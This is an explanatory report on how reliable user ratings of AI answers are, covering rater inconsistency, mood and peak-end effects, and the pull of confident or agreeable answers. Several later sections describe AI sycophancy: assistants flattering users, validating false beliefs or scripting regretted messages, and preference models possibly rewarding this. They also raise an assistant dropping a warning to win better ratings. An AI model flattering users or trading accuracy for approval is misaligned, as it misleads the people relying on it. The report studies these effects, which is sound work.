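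Individual raters can also agree closely. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators scored 300 model answers, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.967. Raters can easily agree this well when they share detailed criteria or judge answers that range from excellent to useless. Users choosing between two decent answers are likely to agree less.

### People who rated the same answers twice

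Few studies seem to have asked people to rate the same AI answers twice. The closest to real product use is the three-day repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Its ten participants chose between two answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, one written with their personal details and one without. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The researchers had picked the pairs that differed most in substance, so the answers weren't near-duplicates.

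In the flip model, 68% self-agreement gives an *e* of 20%, which would shrink any true gap between versions by two fifths. That estimate is probably too high, because participants could answer "about the same", and anyone who did so the second time was counted as not repeating their choice. Ties made up 18% of the usable judgements in the full study. If they were as common among the repeats, *e* would be about 10%. The 68% also has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, because it comes from 75 comparisons, and the margin is wider if some of the ten people were much less consistent than others.

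Self-agreement also limits how well anyone can predict a rating. People repeated their strong preferences 73.9% of the time, which implies an *e* of about 15%. A program that always predicted someone's settled opinion would therefore be right about 85% of the time. This limit is higher than self-agreement because the program would be wrong only when that person flipped, whereas two ratings can disagree if either one flips. The study's own model predicted strong preferences correctly 72.8% of the time, which is close to the self-agreement rate but about 12 points below the limit.

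A developer can't replace a repeat test with simulated users. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to talk to four models and judge them, then had GPT-4o play each person in the same experiment. The simulated users ranked the models in much the same order overall, but on individual judgements they did far worse than a baseline based on people's consistency with themselves.

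Ratings can also be inconsistent because the assistant may write a new answer each time it gets the same question. In *Compare without Despair* (Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta, 2024), paid raters compared two models' summaries of 100 news articles, seeing five different pairs for each article. They picked the same model only 46% of the time. This shows that a vote on one pair of answers is weak evidence of which model a person prefers. It doesn't measure test-retest reliability, because the summaries were new in each pair. Raters were more consistent when the two models' summaries were easier to tell apart.

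### Film ratings as a benchmark

Recommender-system researchers ran re-rating studies well before chatbots became common. *Denoising explicit feedback for recommender systems* (Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues, 2011), a patent application from the telecoms company Telefónica, builds on a 2009 study in which three of the same researchers measured how inconsistently people rate films. The inconsistency, expressed as a root-mean-square error (a typical gap that gives extra weight to large differences), ranged from 0.56 to 0.82 rating points. The factors they examined included the order in which people saw the films and the time between ratings.

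In recommender research, the "magic barrier" is the lowest error that any prediction program can be expected to reach. It is above zero because people rate inconsistently, so even a program that knew someone's settled opinion of a film would sometimes mispredict their rating. *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems* describes a study that measured this inconsistency among users of a commercial film site, which shows that a company can run such a test on a live product.

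Amatriain and colleagues propose using repeat ratings to clean the data. If a person's two ratings of a film are far apart, their method deletes the original. If the ratings differ slightly, it keeps the one closer to the middle of the scale. They report that predictions improved, and that repeating very high or very low ratings helped more than repeating moderate ones, even though moderate ratings were less consistent.

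The method doesn't transfer well to thumbs, which have no middle option. Any rating that switched between up and down would be deleted, leaving mostly ratings of clearly good or clearly bad answers. That might suit someone training a model, but it would bias a satisfaction figure in the same way as selection by quality.

### Paid raters and volunteers

Most of these figures come from people doing a paid task. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 31,250 ratings of AI answers, and accepted only native English speakers with 100 to 10,000 previous submissions on the recruitment site Prolific and an approval rate of at least 99%. It paid them an average of $15 an hour. Broukhim and colleagues showed each participant one plainly nonsensical answer and excluded the 12 out of 106 people who preferred it. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dropped 151 of its 972 main judgements because of incomplete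 answers, failed attention checks or other odd behaviour. A dashboard also counts thumbs from people who would have failed such checks.

Paid raters must also judge every item, even when they have no opinion, and they usually judge answers to someone else's question. Volunteers using a product know what they needed and choose when to click. Their ratings could be more stable than paid raters' because people repeat strong preferences more often than weak ones, and volunteers may click mainly when they feel strongly. But their ratings could also be less stable because they aren't paid to read the whole answer.

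On average, the outside text raters recruited by Broukhim and colleagues scored answers within half a point, on a 100-point scale, of the people who had held the original conversations. This doesn't show whether the two groups agreed about individual answers, and the people in the original conversations were also study participants. BlenderBot's crowdworkers were much more lenient than its real users. A product team should therefore measure the flip rate among its own users.

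### A repeat test for a product team

The team asks a random sample of users to rate one answer each, with the usual buttons and wording. Later it shows them the same question and answer without their first rating and asks again. Half could get the second request after three days and half after three weeks. If second ratings match the first much less often after three weeks than after three days, some users have probably changed their minds, and the three-day figure is the better estimate of error. The team should also ask whether the person has used the answer since, because someone who has found a mistake in it has a good reason to change their rating.

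Suppose 500 people reply both times.

| | Thumbs-up the second time | Thumbs-down the second time |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up the first time | 375 | 50 |
| Thumbs-down the first time | 50 | 25 |

The two ratings match for 400 people, or 80%, so *e* is about 11%. With 500 people, the margin of error gives a range of 9% to 14%. Kappa is only 0.22, because 85% of the ratings are positive each time and chance alone would produce 74.5% agreement. Of the people who pressed thumbs-up, 88% pressed it again, but only a third of those who pressed thumbs-down repeated their rating. A developer who reads every complaint would spend much of the time on answers that the same users would rate thumbs-up a few days later.

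Equal numbers of people switched in each direction, as random flips would produce. If 80 had switched from up to down and 20 from down to up, the team would need to look for a cause, such as answers that seemed right until people tried them. People who reply to two requests are probably more careful than average, so the flip rate among all users may be somewhat higher.

Thumbs ratings this lopsided can measure little about taste, so the team should also test whether people repeat their choices between two versions. The questions need to contain nothing private, because several people will see each one. Each person chooses between two answers and judges the same pair again later with the sides swapped. A different person also judges the pair. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes a similar design, in which annotators rated how alike two answers were.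 After a long delay, they saw some pairs again in reverse order. They also saw pairs of identical answers, as a check that they were paying attention, and gave these the top score in 46 of 48 cases. Following Ghosh and colleagues, the team should also have each version answer every question several times.

Suppose people repeat their own choice 80% of the time and match another person's choice 65% of the time. The formula for labellers then implies that two people share a preference on 75% of the pairs. Of the 35 percentage points of disagreement between people, 20 would remain even if everyone had the same tastes, and differences in taste add the other 15. The team could address the inconsistency by collecting more votes or asking a clearer question, and the differences in taste by checking whether one group of users consistently prefers the older version.

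If people repeat their own choice only about half the time, they have no stable preference between the two versions. More votes wouldn't help, and the team would do better to ask something users can answer reliably, such as whether the code ran.

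## How mood and the end of a conversation colour a rating

Random flips push ratings up about as often as down, but a user's mood and the way a conversation ends can push them in one direction. A user irritated by a bad commute may mark down every answer that morning. Another whose long conversation ended well may overlook how badly most of it went. Psychologists studied both influences long before people rated chatbots, in studies involving cold water, medical procedures and rainy days. Their results show what to look for in an assistant's ratings, but the effects may differ in size.

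### Mood, recency and the peak-end rule

The mood a user brings to a conversation shifts the rating regardless of what the assistant did. Under the recency effect, later parts of a conversation count for more than earlier ones, so a disastrous second answer matters less with each answer that follows. Under the peak-end rule, people judge an episode by its most intense moment, good or bad, and by its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted, so the same answer still counts against the assistant when the conversation is over.

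Suppose we could score a user's reaction to each of five answers from −3 to +3. In the table below, the recency column gives each answer half the weight of the next. The peak-end column is the midpoint between the last score and the score furthest from zero.

| Conversation | Scores in order | Average | Recency | Peak-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2, +2, +2, +2, −3 | +1.0 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| B | −1, −1, −1, −1, +3 | −0.2 | +1.1 | +3.0 |
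| C | −3, +1, +1, +1, +1 | +0.2 | +0.9 | −1.0 |

Conversation A has the higher average, but recency and the peak-end rule both predict a higher rating for B. We can't separate the two effects by comparing A and B, because the most intense moment comes last in both. Conversation C separates them because it opens with a serious mistake and then goes reasonably well. A user influenced only by recency would press thumbs-up, while one who followed the peak-end rule would press thumbs-down. A bad mood would lower all three ratings by about the same amount without changing their order.

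Preferring B to A is sometimes reasonable. Suppose the user wants a spreadsheet formula. In A, the assistant explains everything well but then gives a formula that doesn't work. In B, it fails four times and then gives one that does. The last answer deserves most of the weight here because it determines whether the user gets a working formula. But if the +3 in B is for a polite goodbye after four useless answers, the user leaves with nothing and the high rating is misleading.

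### Cold water and colonoscopies

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, asked 32 male students to put one hand in painfully cold water (14°C) for 60 seconds. In a longer trial, the students did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water warmed by about one degree, which was still unpleasant. Within half an hour, they chose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 chose the longer one, although it contained all the pain of the short trial and more. In a repeat of the experiment, 24 of 37 people made the same choice.

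Most of the students seem to have chosen the longer trial because it ended better. They had reported their discomfort throughout on a meter from 0 to 14. Among the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points in the last 30 seconds, 17 chose the longer trial. Of the other 11, who had felt little or no relief, six chose the shorter one. Most students knew which trial had lasted longer, but their choices had little to do with that. They nearly always chose the trial they remembered as less uncomfortable.

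The paper also describes an earlier study in which the task was more like reading a chat log. People saw a series of discomfort scores, supposedly recorded every five minutes by someone having an unpleasant experience, and judged how bad the whole episode was. They considered 2, 5, 8 much worse than 2, 5, 8, 4, although the second series is the first with five more minutes of discomfort. The average of the worst and last scores is 8 for the first series and 6 for the second. Across all the series, the worst and last scores together accounted for 94% of the variation in people's judgements, and adding the duration explained only another 3%.

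Redelmeier and Kahneman found a similar pattern among hospital patients in a 1996 study. Patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, reported their discomfort every minute. The procedures lasted between 4 and 69 minutes, but the duration made no significant difference to how patients rated the experience, either straight afterwards or a month later. Their discomfort at the worst moment and at the end predicted those ratings well. Ratings by doctors and nurses who had been in the room followed the same pattern.

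The researchers didn't control how these patients' procedures ended, so the study couldn't show that a better ending causes a better memory. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (*Memories of colonoscopy*, 2003) tested this in a randomized trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. On a 10-point scale, this group reported less pain in the final minutes (1.7, compared with 2.5 for the other patients) and rated the whole procedure as less unpleasant (4.4, compared with 4.9).

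The two groups' overall ratings differed by half a point, although their average pain during the procedure differed by only 0.2. Part of the half point could be chance, because the patients with the gentler ending had reported slightly less pain even before the doctors did anything different. The difference in behaviour was less clear than the difference in ratings. Over the next five years or so, 53% of the patients with the gentler ending came back for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the others, and this gap was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for patients' histories and test results.

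The same trial also shows the limits of the rule. Average pain had the strongest correlation with patients' overall ratings, at 0.56, followed by pain at the worst moment, at 0.44. Although a gentler ending improved patients' memory of the procedure, pain in the last three minutes correlated with their ratings at 0.33, about the same as pain in the first three (0.32).

### How far the rule holds

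*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, a 2022 meta-analysis, pooled 174 results and found a correlation of 0.58 between the peak and end of an experience and people's later judgement of it. That is strong by the standards of psychology, and stronger than the correlation for how long the experience lasted or how it began. But the average of the whole experience predicted people's judgements about as well.

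This makes sense because the average and the peak-end score usually agree. When every answer in a conversation is good, so are its best moment, its end and its average. The two scores differ in conversations like A, B and C, where one answer is much better or worse than the others. A developer can probably ignore the peak-end rule if users mostly have short conversations with answers of similar quality, but not if they spend an hour trying to fix a bug.

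The evidence is weaker outside the laboratory. According to Scharbert (2025), some studies of people's well-being in daily life support the peak-end rule, but others found an effect only of the peak or only of the end. Some found neither effect once they accounted for the average.

Kahneman and colleagues expected exceptions to the rule. They thought that duration would matter when an episode was much longer or shorter than expected, and that it would also matter whether things were getting better or worse. They suspected that the beginning sometimes dominates. In some cases only the end may count, such as when someone enjoys hoping for a good outcome and is then disappointed. This could easily happen with an assistant that seems close to a solution for forty minutes and never gets there.

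### Mood carried in from elsewhere

The best-known experiments on mood appear in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983), by the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore. In one, an interviewer telephoned 84 students on sunny or rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. Students reported more satisfaction on sunny days, but if the interviewer first asked about the weather, rain no longer lowered their ratings.

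Schwarz and Clore (2003) suggest in *Mood as Information* that people judge something partly by asking themselves how they feel about it. They can then mistake a mood they already had for a reaction to the thing itself, unless something points them to the mood's real cause. In an earlier laboratory experiment, 61 students described a happy or sad event in a small soundproofed room. The sad students rated their lives less harshly if the researchers had told them that the room made people feel depressed.

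Schwarz and Clore distinguish moods from emotions such as anger, which have an obvious cause. On their account, a user who is furious with her landlord knows why, so she is less likely to rate the assistant lower because of it. The risk may be greater an hour later, when the anger has faded and she is irritable without knowing why.

Later studies cast doubt on the size of the effect. In *Rain & Happiness*, Simonsohn (2015) points out that the reported effect of the weather on satisfaction, 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, is larger than the gap of about 1.5 points between people who had recently married and people who had recently been widowed. He cites an Australian study with 90,000 observations that found essentially no effect of the weather. In a survey of more than a million Americans, Lucas (2013) found that most weather conditions had no relationship with life satisfaction and the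 rest had a very small one.

One possible defence of Schwarz and Clore's result is that their interviewers called on the first sunny days after a long grey spell, when the weather should affect people most. Simonsohn replies that the difference came from the rainy days, when students were unhappier, and that those days fell several days into a spell of similar weather. He doesn't think the failed replications disprove the theory. Even if large surveys show that the weather doesn't change how people rate their lives, mood still might.

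In *The effect of mood on judgments of subjective well-being*, Yap, Wortman and colleagues (2016) ran nine studies, some of them close copies of earlier experiments, with about 2,000 people in total. Most found no significant effect, and the significant effects were much smaller than the original ones. The 1983 figures are therefore not a sound basis for estimating how far a bad mood lowers a star rating.

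Mood may influence ratings of an AI's answer more than people's judgements of their own lives, because they have had years to form a view of their lives and only seconds to form one of the answer. *Mood-congruent judgment is a general effect* offers some support. Its three studies, with 202, 1,065 and 524 people, found that people's everyday moods also coloured judgements that had nothing to do with themselves. Happier people, for example, considered good weather more likely. But the studies relied on the moods people already had, and a cheerful temperament might make someone both happier and more generous in their judgements. Mood probably affects some ratings of assistants, but these studies don't show by how much.

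### From cold water to conversations

Applying peak-end findings about painful procedures to chatbots is an extrapolation, and there are reasons to expect differences. Patients rate past pain from memory, but a user can scroll up and see that the first four answers were useless. A conversation with an assistant also often produces something the user keeps, such as a letter or a piece of code, while a painful procedure is mostly something to get through. If users judge the conversation by that result, their ratings will look like a peak-end effect even though the judgment is sensible.

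The effects should also depend on what the user rates. A thumb under a single answer rates something the user has just read, so memory has little to distort. The stars that Copilot Studio collects at the end of a conversation and the question that Claude Code asks about a session require a judgement of the whole, which is much closer to what the cold-water students had to do. Even a thumb on one answer can reflect some annoyance with earlier ones, but in that case the assistant caused the mood.

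A developer can test for the peak-end rule in its own product by asking a sample of users to score each answer as they read it and then rate the whole conversation. Where the average, the recency-weighted score and the peak-end score disagree, as in conversations A and C, the developer can see which is closest to the overall rating. Scoring every answer might itself make people dwell on the worst and last ones. Kahneman and colleagues had the same worry about their discomfort meter, so they left it out when they repeated the experiment. To check for this effect, the developer could have a second group give only the overall rating and compare the two groups' ratings.

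### What averages out

If users' moods have nothing to do with which answer they get, the effects on their ratings tend to cancel. Suppose mood typically moves a rating by half a star in either direction. The typical error from mood in an average over *n* users is then 0.5/√*n*, which shrinks as ratings accumulate. But if the assistant also starts to end every conversation with a warm closing line that adds a tenth of a star to each rating, the average rises by a tenth of a star however many users give ratings.

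| Number of users rating | Typical error from mood | Gain from the closing line |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 stars | 0.1 stars |
| 100 | 0.05 stars | 0.1 stars |
| 10,000 | 0.005 stars | 0.1 stars |

With four ratings, differences in users' moods would hide the effect of the closing line. With 10,000, those differences nearly average out, and the gain is twenty times the standard error. Collecting more ratings makes the team more confident that the new version is better, even if only the closing line improved.

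Moods don't always average out, even in large samples. An outage or exam season may put many users in a bad mood at once, so a comparison between this week's ratings and last week's can partly reflect their mood. An A/B test avoids this because both groups use the assistant in the same week. Mood can also depend on the topic. People who ask about a frightening diagnosis are probably feeling worse than people who want a recipe, and the assistant's medical answers could get lower ratings for that reason alone.

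Mood can also bias thumbs ratings because users can only choose up or down. If nearly everyone is mildly satisfied, bad moods will turn some thumbs-ups into thumbs-downs, while good moods can't add many thumbs-ups because most users would have given one anyway. Moods therefore pull the positive share towards 50%, much as randomly flipping some ratings would.

Mood matters more when a system learns from one person's ratings, because there are so few of them. Suppose a user rates two blunt answers on a day when she is tired and two gentle ones on a day when she is well rested. A system that personalizes answers could conclude that she likes gentleness, when she rated the gentle answers higher only because she had slept better. Ratings given in one sitting are especially weak evidence because the same mood affects them all. In the example above, ten ratings from one evening would still have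 a typical error of half a star, while four ratings from four different days would have an error of a quarter of a star, if her moods on those days were independent.

### Endings that the assistant controls

An A/B test balances users' moods across the two groups, but it can't remove the effect of a closing line that is part of the version being tested. If only the new version ends with a warm goodbye and its ratings are higher, the test correctly shows that people rate it more highly, but doesn't show why.

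In the colonoscopy trial, the half-point difference in patients' overall ratings was about a fifth of a standard deviation. If a closing line had an effect of that size on users' satisfaction, a 75% share of positive ratings would rise to about 81%. A kind sentence may well have a smaller effect than three gentler minutes at the end of a painful procedure. But many teams would launch a new version for a gain of six percentage points, so the effect is worth measuring.

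The timing of the rating prompt can have a similar effect. Suppose a user's reactions to five answers are −1, −1, +3, −1 and −2. A user who follows the peak-end rule would give the conversation +3 if asked right after the third answer and +0.5 if asked after the fifth, while the average is −0.4. UX Tigers, a site that gives advice on interface design, considers it fine to ask at a natural completion point but calls it "self-deception with a dashboard" to use the timing of peaks to cover for a bad product. It adds that a good ending won't make up for the hundreds of bad memories left by a product that annoys people every day. This is a designer's opinion without data, but it is a reason to check whether people keep using the product as well as how they rate single sessions.

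A developer can measure the effect of an ending by adding the closing line to a random half of the conversations and keeping the answers identical. It can then compare the two halves' ratings, along with an outcome the line can't change, such as whether the code ran. If ratings rise but the code works no more often, the ending caused the rise. The developer can then subtract that effect when it compares a version that has such a line with one that doesn't, or test both without the line. It should measure again after changing the wording. A narrower question can also help, because a pleasant goodbye is less likely to influence the answer to "Did the formula work?" than to "How was this session?"

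A better ending can also be good for the user. Redelmeier and colleagues wanted patients to remember their colonoscopies as less unpleasant so that they would return for screening that could save their lives. Similarly, an assistant reviewing the café owner's plan could open with the unrealistic lunch figure and finish with the steps she can take to fix it. She would get the same information as if the warning came last, and she might rate the review more highly and be more willing to ask for another. It would be a problem if the assistant left out the warning because reviews without it get better ratings.

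## Telling a pleasing tone from a good answer

The rest of an answer can please readers without being right, just as its closing line can. It can agree with them, sound confident, look thorough or be kind. If people reward these qualities as well as correctness, a team can raise its share of positive ratings without making any answer more accurate. Some researchers have tested this by changing an answer's tone and checking whether its rating changes. Others have searched large collections of votes for what the winning answers have in common.

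### Confident errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) estimates how much different kinds of error lower the overall score people give a text. Crowdworkers checked 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by AI models, for ten kinds of error, and a different group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the score most. False statements and misreported source material lowered it much less, probably because a reader can see a refusal at a glance but has to check a fact.

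Asking about accuracy separately doesn't solve this. The researchers included some texts that answered a different request. These were no less true, and the researchers told people to judge truth regardless of the request. People still marked these texts as containing more false statements and more self-contradictions. They seem to have formed a bad impression and let it affect their other ratings. An "accurate" box on a feedback form may therefore partly measure the same general impression as the thumb.

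To test tone directly, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write in a certain way, such as cautiously and uncertainly, "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", or in simple or complex language. The models wrote 1,500 texts this way, and separate groups of people scored their overall quality, errors and tone. Because an instruction about tone can also change what a model claims, the researchers checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error.

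Crowdworkers missed some false statements overall, but they missed more in assertive texts and fewer in cautious ones. They also reported more false statements in cautious texts than in texts written without tone instructions, whereas the researchers found fewer in the cautious texts. The cautious texts tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers knew what they were looking for, so their checks are not a neutral standard, but the crowdworkers were apparently wrong even about which texts had more false statements.

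More assertive texts got better overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This was partly deserved, because models told to be cautious refused 24% of requests, compared with 3.5% without the instruction, and refusals aren't useful. The researchers excluded refusals when they compared error counts, so refusals don't explain the missed errors. The researchers also found fewer false statements in texts with complex language, but the crowdworkers noticed no difference.

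### Agreement in the votes

Agreement is harder to study than tone because it changes what an answer claims. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for it in HH-RLHF, a public collection of choices that crowdworkers made between pairs of AI answers. They took 15,000 pairs and had GPT-4 compare the two answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted this model:

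P(A preferred to B) = σ(*α*₁*φ*₁ + *α*₂*φ*₂ + … + *α*₂₃*φ*₂₃)

Each *φ* is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B does and 0 if neither has more. Each *α* is the weight of that feature in people's choices, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) turns the sum into a probability. The model predicted 71.3% of choices it hadn't seen, about as many as a preference model (a kind of reward model) with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

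No single feature changed the probability that people preferred an answer by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. People also rewarded truthfulness, but a flattering answer can still beat a truthful one. For example, if being more truthful and agreeing with the user each give an answer a 56% chance of winning when everything else is equal, each has a weight of 0.24. A truthful answer and an agreeable one are then equally likely to win. If the agreeable answer is also friendlier, and friendliness has the same weight, it wins 56% of the time.

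This analysis relied on GPT-4's judgement instead of a fact-check, so it may have counted some confident falsehoods as truthful. In a separate test, Sharma and colleagues compared answers that corrected a user's mistake with well-written answers that confirmed it. People tended to prefer the correction, but not reliably.

The researchers also examined the preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. When they picked answers that scored highly on it, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased. These answers were less truthful than those chosen after adding to the model's input a dialogue in which the user explicitly asked for the truth.

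These results don't show how often agreement was the right response, since a good answer agrees when the user says something true. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a program that first judges whether the user's claim is valid, then scores how far the answer goes along with it, from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). In a check on 299 examples, the program's verdict matched that of most human labellers on 92%.

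They applied it to HH-RLHF and two newer collections. Chatbot Arena is a public site where users vote between answers, usually from two different models. Community Alignment contains choices by people in five countries and was built to study differences in values. Each margin in the table is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

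| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both were equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Margin, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Margin, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Margin, contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
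| Margin, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and concentrated where agreeing is often appropriate. That fits HH-RLHF and Community Alignment fairly well, but it fits Chatbot Arena less well, because the widest margin there is for moral or interpersonal claims that the program judged to be wrong. The Arena's margin also grew from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones, while in HH-RLHF it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9. Of the collections, the Arena is the most like a real product, since its users choose for themselves which answer they like.

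Some of these categories are small. If the invalid moral claims in the Arena came from only 100 comparisons, the smallest number the researchers report, the 23.4 figure would have a margin of error of about 13 points. The analysis also considers only agreeableness, so an agreeable answer may have won because it was better written. But the differences between the collections are a good reason not to assume that a product's users like flattery as much, or as little, as the people in one dataset.

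### Length and formatting

Length was the most common reason Zhang and colleagues listed for annotators disagreeing about pairs of answers, and formatting was nearly as common. Tastes clearly vary, but an overall preference for longer or neater answers can still distort a ranking of models. The kind of regression that Sharma and colleagues used can correct for this if the analyst includes each answer's length and its number of headings, lists and bold phrases alongside the identity of the model that wrote it. The estimate for each model then describes how it would do against a rival whose answers had the same length and formatting.

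Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, a lead of 0.41 in log-odds. If A's longer and more heavily formatted answers account for 0.30 of that, most of its lead comes from style, and A would win about 53% of votes against a version of B with a similar style.

This correction can also go too far. A thorough answer is usually longer than a careless one, so removing the whole effect of length from the ratings also removes some of the credit for thoroughness. The regression can't separate padding from substance, because both add words, but an experiment can. A team could show one group of users a short answer, a second group the same answer with its points restated at greater length, and a third group an answer as long as the second but with useful new information. If the padded answer scores higher than the short one and as well as the informative one, users are rewarding length itself.

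### Flattering advice about real conflicts

The clearest recent experiments on what users reward concern advice about quarrels. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported two experiments, with 1,604 people in total, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They published the work in *Science* in 2026 under the same title, with a third experiment that brought the total to 2,405.

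In the first, 804 people imagined being in one of four disputes taken from Reddit, where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Half the replies were warm and human-like, and half were neutral and machine-like. Participants didn't know the community's verdict. They rated the reply and reported how right they felt and how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

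The second experiment, with 801 people, reused the neutral replies, but some participants were told that a person had written them and others that an AI had. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it in an eight-round live chat with a model set up either to flatter or not. The flattering model endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

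| | Imagined dispute, varying style | Imagined dispute, varying stated author | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

On seven-point scales, people rated flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than disapproving ones, and in the live chats those who got flattering replies were 13% more likely to say they would come back. Flattered participants were also less inclined to mend the relationship with the other person in the dispute. When participants wrote to that person, 75% of those who had received the disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the flattering one.

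A warm style, by contrast, had no significant effect on the quality ratings, on how right people felt or on their willingness to repair. Its only significant effect was on trust in the AI's integrity, which flattery raised less when the reply was also warm. The experiment could have missed a small effect of warmth on the quality ratings, but it suggests that people rewarded the verdict in their favour. A developer who only toned down the friendly phrasing would not change that verdict.

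The experiment that varied the stated author held the content fixed most strictly, because both groups read identical words. People who thought a person had written the reply rated its quality 0.64 points higher than those who thought an AI had. The label alone had as large an effect as flattery did in the first experiment. But it didn't change how much the reply swayed people. Those who trusted the AI's advice less were just as likely to feel they were in the right after reading it.

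Cheng and colleagues also found that participants often described flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". A fairness question on a feedback form would therefore probably not detect flattery.

The flattering and disapproving replies differed in whom they blamed. The study had no neutral reply, because people often read the researchers' attempts at one as approval. So the difference in ratings reflects both the pleasure of being told you are right and the sting of being told you are wrong. In the live chats, no community had judged the participants' own conflicts, and the model may have been right to support some of the participants. All participants were in the United States, and they gave their ratings immediately, before the advice had any consequences.

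### Thumbs on Claude's answers

*Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic's study of its own users, has the opposite strengths, with a very large number of real ratings but no control over the answers. It looked for three ways in which a conversation with Claude could lead people astray. The conversation could distort their beliefs, for example by agreeing that neighbours were spying on them. It could distort their value judgements, when they asked Claude to decide who was right or whether a partner was a bad person. And it could distort their actions, when they sent messages or made personal decisions that Claude had scripted. The study calls these risks "disempowerment potential" because the transcripts usually showed the risk but not what happened afterwards.

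Claude Opus 4.5 rated each conversation's level of each of the three risks as none, mild, moderate or severe. The researchers first used this method on 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe risks were rare. The most common, distorted beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate of moderate or severe risk, at roughly 8%, compared with under 1% for software development.

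They then ran the same program on more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of positive ratings than rated conversations overall. Because people rate some topics more generously than others, the researchers also compared conversations within each topic and found the same pattern.

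Some transcripts contained signs that the harm had already happened. Some users had sent a message that Claude wrote and then said things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". The share of positive ratings was well below average where people had acted on the assistant's words or value judgements and showed such regret, but it stayed above average where people had adopted false beliefs. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, these users appeared to have acted on the beliefs, and in some cases had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages.

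How the researchers identified these cases partly explains both results. They recognised harmful actions largely by expressions of regret, so they mostly found users who had already complained, and many of those users would press thumbs-down. Someone who sent the same message and was happy with it would not be flagged. The signs of a false belief include remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", and someone who writes that will probably press thumbs-up. The ratings are therefore weak evidence that people mark advice down once they know its results, and better evidence that people don't report mistakes they haven't discovered.

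The comparison has three limits. The study assigned each thumb to the entire conversation, so a thumbs-up for a recipe could count as approval of a chat that went wrong elsewhere. Only volunteers rate, and people who ask an assistant to make romantic decisions for them may rate more generously whatever it tells them. Nobody rated an alternative answer, either. If 80% of ratings were positive in the risky conversations and 74% in the rest, the people in the risky conversations might have given 85% positive ratings to an assistant that questioned their beliefs more gently.

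Possible errors in the program's ratings add some doubt. More than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a person's, but the scale has only four levels. A program that answered "mild" every time would be within one level except when the right answer was "severe". Mistakes of one level matter because the comparison depends on separating mild from moderate.

### What a preference model rewarded

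If users approve of such conversations, training on their approval could produce more of them. *Who's in Charge?* tested this on a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations in which the next answer could lead the user astray, then kept the 360 most likely to produce such an answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each, and a grading program marked which ones supported the distortion.

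They then used best-of-*N* sampling, which takes *N* answers and keeps the one the preference model scores highest. The larger *N* is, the more the model's preferences shape the result. Suppose 30% of answers support the distortion and *N* is 4. A model that always favours such answers would pick one whenever at least one of the four supported the distortion, which is 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). A model that always avoids them would pick one only when all four did, about 1% of the time (0.3⁴). A model whose scores don't depend on whether an answer supports the distortion would pick one 30% of the time, however large *N* was.

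The rate of distorting answers changed little as *N* increased, so training had not given Anthropic's preference model the strong preference for such answers that the thumbs might have led one to expect. But it had not taught the model to avoid them either. The prompts were artificial and chosen to be difficult, and an average near the middle could also hide a preference for bad answers on some prompts and against them on others.

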